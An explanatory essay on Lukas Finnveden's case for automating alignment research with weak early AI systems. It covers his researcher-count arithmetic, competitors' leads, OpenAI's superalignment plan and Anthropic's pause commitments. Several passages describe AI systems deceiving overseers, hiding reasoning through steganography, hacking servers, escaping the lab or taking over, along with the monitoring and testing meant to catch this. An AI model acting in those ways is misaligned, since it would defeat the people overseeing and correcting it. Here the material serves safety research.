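# Lukas Finnveden on automating alignment research before AI becomes dangerous

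## Finnveden's argument for putting early AI systems to work on alignment

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, while capabilities research is work on making them more capable, whatever people use them for. AI systems that can do research could speed up both. One that does alignment research with little or no human help is called an automated alignment researcher. Such systems matter most to people who worry about takeover risk, the chance that AI systems seize control from humans. These people could get a great deal of alignment research done in a short time, but they would have to rely on automated researchers before anyone knows how to make very capable AI systems reliable.

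Lukas Finnveden weighed that bargain in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, a short post published on 26 May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that has long hosted discussion of AI risk, and on its specialist sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. He worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk, but wrote the post in a personal capacity. Before that, he was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought, a research organisation that publishes some of his essays. He has a computer science degree from KTH Royal Institute of Technology and has since become a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

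### Why weaker systems might be enough

Finnveden thought in 2023 that nobody had an alignment method that was particularly scalable (able to keep working as AI systems became more able) or particularly competitive (requiring little extra money or time, and little loss of performance, compared with ignoring safety). If the first AI system that needed aligning were a superintelligence, an AI much more able than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, there would be little reason for optimism. But developers will probably have weaker systems first. A method that would fail on a superintelligence may still work on a system that is useful in research and unable to take over. Such systems could vastly increase the labour going into alignment before any AI has both the capability and the motivation to seize control.

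Splitting alignment into two problems helps explain why existing methods might stretch that far. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training signal that rewards what the developers want. Inner alignment is the problem of using that signal to produce a system that pursues the intended goal, rather than some other goal that also earns high scores during training. A school can fail in both ways with an exam. The exam may test the wrong thing, or it may test the right thing and still produce pupils who care only about marks and cheat when unsupervised.

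Outer alignment is daunting for a system that acts freely in the world, because whoever rewards it has to judge whether the consequences of its actions are good. On Finnveden's account, overseers of a system that only does alignment research need to recognise progress on sub-problems of alignment and spot dangerous actions, such as an attempt to hack the servers. They don't have to write down human values or foresee the distant effects of a policy. Training the system to imitate productive human researchers might help with recognising progress. It is still a substantial assumption that overseers can tell good alignment research from bad, and if they can't, they will also reward work that only looks like progress.

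Finnveden does not claim that any of this solves inner alignment. He expects inner misalignment to be easier to notice in less capable models, and he points out that developers can limit the damage a model does before it reaches superintelligence. They can give it fewer opportunities to cause a catastrophe or escape the lab, and they can train many other AIs to recognise such attempts and raise the alarm. These precautions can work even if the system has bad goals, as long as it is too weak to get around them, so the argument depends on the weakness of early systems at least as much as on their alignment.

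The weakness of early AI systems would matter less if developers could run enough of them. Finnveden expected developers to be able to run hundreds of thousands of subhuman models, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person, before they had broadly superhuman ones. By his rough calculation, even a small lead over competitors could then allow an enormous amount of research.

### Why he still calls these worlds scary

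Finnveden still calls worlds that depend on early AI systems doing alignment research "fundamentally scary", because nobody knows in what order the relevant abilities will arrive. If AI systems become good at hacking or deceiving their overseers before they become good at alignment research, there may be no period when they are both useful and safe enough to use.

Even if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, timing is still a problem. AI will probably become better at capabilities research at around the same time, which would make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Joe Carlsmith, replying to a comment on his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, in which case automation would speed up capabilities research more.

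Finnveden wrote that once AI can speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence will be years or months away, citing Tom Davidson's work on how quickly AI might go from useful to far beyond human ability. A threefold speed-up lasting six months would yield eighteen months of research at the old pace, which would help but hardly transform the field. Much larger speed-ups might follow, but they would come during the most dangerous period. He therefore thought it "hugely important" to raise the chance of deliberate, collective slow-downs at key moments, since the same AI help is far more useful if the people using it have time to stop when something looks wrong.

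Finnveden saw two main ways for a rushed attempt to fail. There may be no AI system that can boost alignment research enough without itself being dangerous. Or such a system may exist, but its developers may misjudge the danger, so the attempt to solve alignment leads directly to a takeover. He thought the idea should make readers more optimistic if they had already worried about AI accelerating capabilities research but had never considered that it might accelerate alignment research. For readers who considered both possibilities at once, he did not know whether the net effect on the probability of catastrophe was good or bad.

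### Two senses of "dangerous"

Much of the argument depends on when an AI system's capabilities become dangerous, and Finnveden notes that "dangerous" covers a spectrum. At one end are capabilities that are dangerous only if sufficiently incautious actors develop and deploy them. For example, a model might be able to break into computer networks if its developer gave it free access to the internet, but a careful lab could run it under strict limits and constant monitoring. At the other end are capabilities that would make a model dangerous even if a cautious developer combined them with the best available alignment techniques.

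| Sense of "dangerous" | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Dangerous in the hands of incautious actors | How long is there until such actors cause an AI takeover, if nobody regulates them or otherwise makes them careful? |
| Dangerous even with the best available safeguards | Which models could a maximally cautious developer use, and so how large a speed-up to alignment research can anyone expect? |

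"Dangerous" can mean dangerous in careless hands or dangerous despite every precaution, and confusing the two makes the plan look either hopeless or easy. If it always had the first meaning, a developer would have to stop using its models just as they became useful. If it always had the second, the developer could work with quite powerful models and forget that a less scrupulous rival with the same technology might cause a disaster first. The plan relies on models that a careful developer can handle but a careless one cannot. Better safeguards let the careful developer use stronger models, and regulation gives that developer more time by delaying the day when a careless one runs a dangerous model without precautions.

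### Many weak steps instead of a few brilliant ones

So far the argument has assumed that the first AI systems to be really useful in research will be fairly weak individually. Finnveden defended that assumption in a separate post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Developers train large language models by running many computations in parallel, and training takes far more computation than running the finished model. When training ends, the same chips can therefore run a huge number of copies. For a model trained on a large fraction of the world's AI chips as of 2023, he estimated that the copies could together produce at least 20 million tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words) per second.

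The world has far fewer than 20 million human AI researchers, so if one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thinking, AI research would already be more than fully automated. AI's total contribution should therefore overtake that of humans earlier, when each token is still worth much less than a second of expert thought. The systems of that period would compensate by using many more tokens. They would produce far more explicit thoughts than a skilled person needs, split problems into small subtasks and delegate them to other AIs, or generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and pick one. Someone using the combined system might take it for a single very clever AI.

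Finnveden says in a footnote that the argument holds only if AIs' numbers and speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they cannot, humans will dominate AI research until AIs finally "get it" and then overtake them by a huge margin, without a long period in which mediocre AI is useful.

If this period does arrive, it should be a good time to supervise AI. A human can read what one of these systems writes, token by token, and will rarely find a leap of thought that a human could not have made. When a result comes from thousands of small steps, people can check each one for problems, which may be impossible with a single superhuman insight. In Finnveden's words, AI will be "more alignable at a fixed level of productivity". He expected the full alignment problem to follow soon afterwards, so the easier period matters only if people use it to gain time or to make progress on alignment.

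The obvious threat to this picture is end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a whole collective of AIs, or one AI's whole train of thought, according to the final result. This might lead the components to exchange strings of numbers that no human can read, or to hide information in ordinary English, a practice called steganography. In the companion post, Finnveden gave several reasons to think the situation would still be safer than it might have been. Large collectives are expensive to run, which limits how much end-to-end training developers can do on them. Developers may also get nearly the same performance by training the parts separately and joining them so that each part's output stays readable. If the parts do develop an "almost-English", decoding it should be easier than working out what goes on inside a neural network, though he admitted that this is a low bar.

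His most developed suggestion was process-based feedback, in which developers train an AI only to recommend actions. They decide what feedback to give by thinking each recommendation through, perhaps after a long investigation with help from other AIs, and reward it if the reasoning holds up. They never base feedback on trying the recommendation out in the real world. When they are not giving feedback, they can carry out the AI's suggestions with less scrutiny. The training signal then gives the AI no reason to steer the world towards any outcome, beyond what is involved in proposing things that look good to humans. Inner alignment remains unsolved, since a system trained this way could still acquire goals of its own.

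A developer who takes the method seriously might have to judge an AI's changes to a program without running the code, which most software teams would find absurd. Finnveden nonetheless thought collectives of subhuman AIs were an unusually promising case for it. If such a collective makes a good suggestion, its merits can typically be broken down in a way a human can follow, because otherwise it is hard to see how subhuman AIs came up with it. The method needs human judgment only for the final round of training, so developers can spend a lot of effort on each judgment. And since the individual models already contain most of the collective's ability, the feedback only has to steer that ability in a productive direction.

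The argument is least convincing where AI abilities are uneven. On a topic where AI is far better than people, a human may not understand its reasoning even one token at a time, and developers may need to train the AI on real-world results to draw out its full ability. Finnveden conceded that automation might not come from large numbers of mediocre AIs. AI might instead take over one task after another, performing each at or above human level, and he thought the analysis would then look quite different.

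### What reasoning models changed

LessWrong's users vote on older posts in an annual review, and the companion post placed 99th in *Voting results for the 2023 Review*, published in February 2025. One reviewer called its fundamental point "quite important" but said it had missed some developments. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, had shown that extra computation at the time of use can make a model more capable, whereas the post had mostly described using it to do more work in parallel. The reviewer therefore thought it unclear that the period ahead would consist of "lots of mediocre thinking". Models had also become faster, with about 100 tokens per second common, compared with the 30 to 40 that Finnveden had reported in 2023.

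Finnveden granted the point about speed and said he would not have anticipated it. On reasoning he gave less ground. The companion post had already described individual systems that think for a long time, and he saw long reasoning as one more way for mediocre thoughts to add up. What mattered, he replied, was whether the safety benefits survive, and he restated them as four hopes:

- If developers do little end-to-end training of models that think at length, supervision stays fairly easy, because the thinking is in English and each step is weak.
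- Such training is expensive, so developers may avoid it by default or accept the cost of doing without it.
- Even after such training, the models' thinking may remain fairly readable in practice.
- A good recommendation reached by thinking in something close to English should have a summary that humans can understand, so developers can reward the argument instead of testing the result.

He thought the o3 results might involve enough end-to-end training to "mostly contradict" the first two hopes, and guessed that the last two survived. This is a substantial retreat, because under the first two, developers would have gotten readable reasoning with little extra effort. The last two depend on reasoning staying readable under pressure and on developers choosing a method that has drawbacks for them. He added that a long chain of thought is slightly harder to check than many short ones, since a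 step in the middle may make no sense without everything before it, but he expected that AIs could help with this at little extra risk.

Outsiders could not easily tell how far developers had already moved towards rewarding results. Finnveden supposed that the most results-based part of the training for o1 and o3 was running code to see whether it passed tests. *Scaling inference*, another LessWrong post from around that time, was more hopeful. It predicted that the additional training of reasoning models would be largely process-based and so probably safer, provided developers banned reasoning in anything other than language.

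By the end of the exchange, Finnveden suspected that "many mediocre or specialized AIs" might be a misleading name for his idea, and he sketched a replacement that doesn't rely on counting tokens. It compares the total computation a model performs when in use with the amount it performs before its thoughts pass through a form humans can read, the amount before it gets any feedback, and the amount before it gets feedback based on real-world results. Raising the total adds a lot of usefulness for relatively little danger. Raising any of the other three seems to add danger. He guessed that o1 had not changed the first of these three, but that o1 and o3 had probably increased the second. The worrying case would be a model that thinks for a week in a form nobody can read and then produces a finished paper in English.

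## How much research a lead over competitors could buy

Finnveden's estimate of how much alignment research AI could do on a short deadline starts with a cautious coalition, a leading developer or group of developers willing to slow down for safety. If the coalition has a lead of X months, its competitors need X months to reach its current level of technology. It keeps that lead as long as it leaks nothing and moves as fast as its competitors will once they reach the same level. So if competitors are going to use AI to accelerate their capabilities research, the coalition has to do so first to keep its lead, and Finnveden expects this to become very dangerous at some point.

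In the simple version of the model, the coalition keeps its lead of X months until further progress would bring a significant takeover risk. It then stops capabilities research and puts all its effort into alignment until competitors catch up. A real coalition would probably become careful gradually and give up some of its lead before that point. How much research the coalition can do in those months depends on how many AI researchers it can run and how much work each does.

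### From a training run to 23 million tokens per second

The number of AI researchers follows from the size of the training run, because the chips that trained a model can run copies of it afterwards. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gives the full derivation, which measures computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and uses four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
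|---|---|---|
| p | Parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model | about 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| k | FLOP per parameter needed to process one token | 4 |
| m | Training tokens per parameter | 20 |
| N | Length of the training run in seconds | 3 × 10⁷ (about a year) |

The true value of k is about 2, but Finnveden doubled it because chips typically reach only half their theoretical speed. He took m from Chinchilla, a 2022 language model whose developers worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data.

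Running the model for one token takes kp FLOP. Training on one token takes about three times as much, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to adjust its parameters, and this takes about twice as much computation as running it. The developer trains on mp tokens, so the whole run takes 3kmp² FLOP. If the run lasts N seconds, the cluster performs 3kmp²/N FLOP per second. Dividing that by kp shows that the cluster can run the model at 3mp/N tokens per second.

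To find p, Finnveden started from an estimate that all the world's GPUs and TPUs, the main chips used for AI, could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in early 2023. He assumed a quarter of them spent a year on one training run, which comes to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Setting this equal to 3kmp² gives a model with about 11 trillion parameters. The formula 3mp/N then gives roughly 22 million tokens per second, or 23 million with Finnveden's rounding. He thought a quarter was probably too generous, since many of the chips lacked the memory to run such a large model efficiently.

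The general pattern does not depend on these exact values. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Developers also often train smaller models on much more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run. This increases the output in Finnveden's formula. With training compute held fixed, using four times as many training tokens per parameter halves the model's size and doubles the number of tokens generated per second.

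### From tokens to researchers

Finnveden measures research in researcher-seconds, where one researcher-second is the alignment progress an average human researcher makes in one second of work. He assumes that when the coalition pauses, its AI can safely produce one researcher-second with 100 tokens, arranged as 10 parallel streams of 10 tokens each. He also assumes that each stream runs at 50 tokens per second. The rest is arithmetic:

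1. At 50 tokens per second each, 23 million tokens per second make 460,000 streams.
2. With 10 streams to a researcher, that is 46,000 AI researchers.
3. Each stream needs 10 tokens for a researcher-second and produces 50 in a second, so each AI researcher works at five times human speed.
4. An AI researcher works 24 hours a day and a human about 8, which makes the AI three times more productive again. It does 15 researcher-months of work in a calendar month.

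Each month of lead is therefore worth 690,000 researcher-months. Finnveden's post gives a smaller figure, 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, because of an error in a footnote. There he divides 23 million tokens per second by 100 to get 230,000 researcher-seconds per second, then divides that by 15 to find the number of researchers. But the 15 includes a threefold gain from working around the clock, which isn't in the 230,000. Dividing by only the fivefold difference in speed gives 46,000 researchers, three times as many as in his post.

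The slip makes his result three times too small, so correcting it helps his case. The figure of 100 tokens per researcher-second matters more, and Finnveden says he "more-or-less made up that number". If the true figure is 1,000, each month of lead provides only 69,000 researcher-months. If the AI uses the extra tokens for more parallel streams, the coalition has 4,600 researchers who still work at five times human speed. If it uses them for longer chains of thought, there are 46,000 researchers who think at half human speed, and a three-month lead gives each of them only four and a half months of work. That would be a serious handicap in research where each result depends on the one before.

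More tokens may also fail to make up for a weaker model. Epoch AI found that developers can trade computation during training for computation during use, but typically only across a few orders of magnitude, after which returns diminish. If the models a coalition can safely use are too weak, they may be unable to produce a researcher-second however many tokens they use.

Finnveden also considers a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation in four months instead of twelve. Training computation rises with the square of the number of parameters, p, so this model has about 32 times as many. The shorter run also requires the chips to work three times as fast. Together these changes multiply 3mp/N by almost 100, which raises his figure of 15,000 researchers to 1.5 million and the corrected figure to about 4.5 million. The run would need 3,000 times the computing power of the first example,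 or 750 times that of all the world's GPUs and TPUs in early 2023.

The coalition might do even better if it could keep raising productivity without making its AIs more dangerous, for example by making controllable AIs more efficient and running more of them. Finnveden's post links to a longer document with a model in which this yields 10 to 1,000 times more researcher hours.

### What could keep the AI researchers from being useful

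Finnveden's first caveat is that the alignment methods may depend on human supervision. Research could then go only as fast as the supervisors, who are few and think slowly compared with AIs. He imagines AIs inventing new programming languages and writing huge programs in them while a human tries to settle a debate about whether one line of code introduces a vulnerability.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how severe this limit can be. Suppose humans still have to do a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster. The whole project then goes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, which can't exceed 1/h however large s becomes. If humans have to do 5% of the work, for example, the project can speed up at most 20-fold.

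If a coalition has 230 human alignment researchers, an extra 690,000 researcher-months per month would multiply their output by about 3,000, which is possible only if humans do no more than about 0.03% of the work. If humans do 5%, the team can match at most 4,600 unaided researchers. This lowers the estimate by a factor of 150, far more than the slip in the footnote raises it. The coalition could raise this limit by moving its capabilities researchers into supervision, or by choosing research that needs little human checking. Ten times as many supervisors would raise the limit tenfold, but it would still be well short of the original figure.

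The same law applies if AI's abilities are uneven. Assuming a fixed number of tokens per researcher-second treats AI as a uniformly slower or faster human, which Finnveden calls unrealistic. If AI took over one task at a time, progress would depend on the tasks humans still had to do. For example, if AI could write code and run experiments but could not judge which results mattered, the coalition would soon have more results than people could read.

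The calculation also uses the entire training cluster to run AI researchers, leaving none of it for experiments, although much alignment research involves training and testing models on the same kind of chips. If the coalition set aside half the cluster for experiments, it would have 23,000 AI researchers, and each month they would share one twenty-fourth of the computation used in the original training run. Training a second model of the same size would take the whole cluster a year. With a lead of a few months, the researchers could study and adjust the existing model but not train another from scratch in a different way to see whether it was safer. The shortage of computing power would hinder theoretical work much less.

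Finally, the coalition needs to be confident that its AI systems are safe, which Finnveden points out is a higher bar than the systems being safe. It may have a model that would do excellent research but have to leave it idle because it lacks evidence that the model is safe. How much work it can hand over to AI will depend partly on alignment research that people did in advance, so the figure of 100 tokens depends on more than the technology.

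### Whether anyone has a lead of several months

In late 2026, the leading US developers appear to be a few months ahead of their Chinese competitors, but not of one another. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

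The lead has probably narrowed since then. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that AI can complete. It also found that the task length open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

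The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its score matched one that a closed US model had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The 93-day figure may overstate Moonshot's lag, because the company had its model before it published the weights. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October, only about seven weeks after the US model it matched. It then scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one public index.

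The size of the lead depends heavily on the measure. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best US and Chinese models within 2.7% of each other. But *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the larger gap may be closer to the truth. The gap is much wider for some abilities. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack ability in a British and US government assessment, against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

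For a single US developer, though, the nearest competitor is another US developer. In Epoch AI's figures from late May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about three points apart. Eight points corresponded to about four months, so three points would be roughly six weeks. The margins of error also overlap so much that the true order of the models could be different. A coalition with a lead of several months would therefore have to include most of the leading US labs, and it is far from certain that they would all agree to pause.

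The table converts leads of different lengths into researcher-years, assuming the hardware in Finnveden's original example. The last column applies the 20-fold ceiling to the imaginary team of 230 people, who would do about 58 researcher-years of work in three months without AI.

| Competitor | Lead | 100 tokens per researcher-second | 1,000 tokens per researcher-second | Team of 230, with 5% of the work left to humans |
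|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading US lab | 1.5 months | 86,000 | 8,600 | at most 600 |
| Best Chinese open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | 170,000 | 17,000 | at most 1,150 |
| Chinese models, average for 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | 400,000 | 40,000 | at most 2,700 |

Even a six-week lead would be very valuable if AI could do nearly all the work, but without that much automation a lab would get comparatively little done in seven months. These leads are all estimated from public models. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, and nobody outside can tell whose unreleased models are furthest ahead. The estimates also measure how long ago the leader was at its competitor's current level, whereas Finnveden's X is how long the competitor will take to reach the leader's current level.

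### How a lead can leak away

A lead could end at once if competitors stole the coalition's models. Finnveden writes that the coalition's main effect on the world would then have been to let incautious actors build superintelligence sooner. The thieves could also put the coalition's automated researchers to work on capabilities.

Competitors can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which it can collect as a customer. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Their advisory says the companies had extracted capabilities from US models since late 2024. It also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese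 AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and also described increasingly sophisticated use of US models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

It is unclear how much of the catching up this explains. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as US companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, a coalition that kept its best models to itself would have a longer lead than today's figures suggest.

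Keeping models private is hard to fund. Training runs are expensive, and Finnveden doubted that a project could keep developing technology for long without selling access to it. A coalition that had already paused would not have to pay for new training runs, but it would still have to pay for the chips its AI researchers were using. It could cover some of that cost by selling its older models, from which competitors have less to learn.

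## OpenAI's superalignment plan and what each plan asks of labs and funders

OpenAI made automated alignment research its official strategy on 5 July 2023, almost six weeks after Finnveden's post appeared. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a new team that they would lead. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

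### How OpenAI meant to build its researcher

The team wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence in stages. Developers at the time relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail on systems much smarter than the people rating them.

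OpenAI's superalignment team planned three steps for the first automated researcher. First, the team would develop a training method for tasks that humans find hard to judge, partly through scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help humans judge AI work they cannot judge alone. Second, it would validate the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. Third, it would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

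In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he expected AI to take over one type of task after another while people did the rest. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because only then would research output rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Those are the maximum increases under Amdahl's law when humans still do 1% or 0.1% of the work.

Leike expected the rest of the industry to automate ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments. His team would concentrate on judgments specific to alignment, such as which experiment would improve oversight. He also thought automation would help alignment more than capabilities research, because far fewer people work on alignment. That depends on how a lab divides its AI workers between the two fields. If both get the same number, the smaller field grows by a larger factor. But if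 AI multiplies everyone's output by ten, capabilities research keeps the same proportional lead.

Filan asked whether a system creative enough to do this research would already be dangerous. Leike called this an empirical question. Developers could measure how well a model lies, or how well it could copy itself off the company's servers, and compare that with how much it helps with research. He also hoped to avoid giving the system long-term goals by having it do small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. People would reward suggestions that looked good, without waiting years to see how the research turned out. This is close to Finnveden's process-based feedback. Leike said it might make the system less capable, which he could accept because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete in the market.

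The plan relies on judging alignment research being easier than doing it. In the simplest kind of scalable oversight, one model writes some code and another writes a critique that points out bugs. To test whether the critiques are honest, Leike proposed a comparison:

1. Take a good answer and insert a subtle flaw.
2. Train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and record how often it succeeds.
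3. Ask the same kind of model for an ordinary critique, and record how often it mentions the flaw.

If the model detects many flaws in step 2 but leaves them out in step 3, the overseers are missing information that the model has. Filan worried that training might still produce critiques that only sound good to people, and a detector that picks out things that only look like flaws. Leike agreed that this was a central problem and wanted to measure it by training deceptive models and checking whether oversight exposed them.

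For those tests, he suggested harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase, so that a model that beat the safeguards would do no damage. He also wanted some checks that developers never used in training, because a model trained to pass a check may learn only to pass it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide such a check, though he considered it neither necessary nor sufficient for solving alignment.

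### What Finnveden advised

Leike's interview is mostly about how to build an automated alignment researcher, while Finnveden's advice is mostly about the conditions in which developers would use one. He put the most weight on good governance, coordination, and concern about the risks among labs and governments, because these make it possible to slow down at the right moment. How well people come to understand alignment may depend less on earlier research than on whether the main actors can stop and study the risks when AI is close to becoming dangerous. Early AI systems might quickly make today's technical research obsolete, but they can't supply agreements and precedents that should be in place before they arrive.

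A lab would also give up a great deal by pausing at a very tense time. Finnveden thought a pause could require broad support within the lab, advance commitments, or pressure from regulators. The lab would have to install safeguards correctly and keep judging whether to go on, and he found it easy to imagine well-intentioned people getting this catastrophically wrong. He also called for exceptional information security.

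Finnveden's technical advice follows from the limited job he wants early AI to do. Alignment methods that are not fully scalable can still be valuable if each generation of systems helps align the next. His example was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Debate may never bring out everything a model knows, but he thought a really well-executed version could be great. Expensive or slow methods, such as having people check far more of the AI's output, can also be useful if a developer with a temporary lead has the money and time for them. But a method that weakens the AI too much leaves it unable to speed up research.

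Finnveden also wanted researchers to prepare well-scoped problems, so that large numbers of subhuman models would have useful work as soon as they arrived. But he warned against counting on these models, because much of the value of today's alignment research comes from the possibility that AI will not greatly speed up some kinds of alignment research before takeover risk becomes large. A field that only wrote instructions for future AI systems would be poorly prepared if those systems came too late.

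### Where the plans differ

| | Finnveden | OpenAI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of AI | Huge numbers of mostly subhuman systems, as able as developers can safely use | Roughly human-level overall, better or worse on particular tasks |
| Deadline | However long the lead lasts | Four years, ending in mid-2027 |
| Resources | In the simple model, the whole training cluster during a pause | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years |
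| Rivals | Their speed determines how much time there is | No role in the plan, apart from an intention to share results |
| When to stop | When further progress would bring significant takeover risk | No condition |
| If it fails | Possibly an AI takeover, which is why a collective slow-down would be safer | Tell the public, then look for more time or another approach |

The two plans differ less in the level of AI than they seem to, since both allow for very uneven abilities. A more important difference is that OpenAI named no finding that would make it pause, though it wrote that managing the risks would require new institutions for governance. Leike was responsible for only part of the problem, and he did see the danger. He described a lab that is fairly sure its system is aligned while some experts remain worried, and that loses perhaps a billion dollars for every week it waits. His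 answer was to get much better at measuring alignment. That would help if the measurements were clear, but in his example they are inconclusive, and someone still has to decide between the lab's view and the experts'.

He hoped to know which techniques to use after two years and to have the automated researcher mostly finished after three. The team would have longer if AI progress was slow, and would have to adapt if superintelligence seemed likely to arrive early, though he did not suggest that OpenAI would delay superintelligence. He thought AI progress was reasonably likely to accelerate very quickly, and that automated researchers would be a good way to keep up. Large training runs take months, so developers would have some time to use one system before its successor was ready.

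### What became of OpenAI's plan

In December 2023 the team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues. It addressed the problem of humans supervising a system smarter than themselves by giving a large model a smaller one as its teacher. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured how much of its advantage survived:

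> share of the gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the best score is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. But it usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that developers use to train their models' behaviour. Burns and colleagues noted that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The paper gave the team a way to study its central problem early, but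 it was far from a method for training an automated researcher.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. They said executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

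The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Even on a generous reading, the amount was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share as the company bought more chips. The team's fate suggests that a project to automate alignment research needs resources that executives cannot easily withhold, which fits Finnveden's warning about institutional support. It is poor evidence about whether such research can work, because the team ended more than a year before Leike's first milestone.

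After the departures, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman emphasised testing the models the company was developing. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal no longer specifies alignment, and a general AI researcher can work on capabilities just as well, so how much it helps with alignment will depend on what OpenAI asks it to do.

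### What labs have promised about slowing down

Anthropic once had something close to the stopping rule that OpenAI's plan lacks. According to Semafor, it had pledged to stop training once AI reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

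Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, still includes promises to delay AI development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
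- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The promise about having a lead closely resembles Finnveden's model of a cautious coalition that uses its lead to work on safety. But the top US labs appear to be only weeks apart, and Anthropic would need clear evidence about models its rivals have not released. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. It also remains free to pause in other situations.

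A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seems likely to follow. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power, which counts both extra chips and better algorithms, would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

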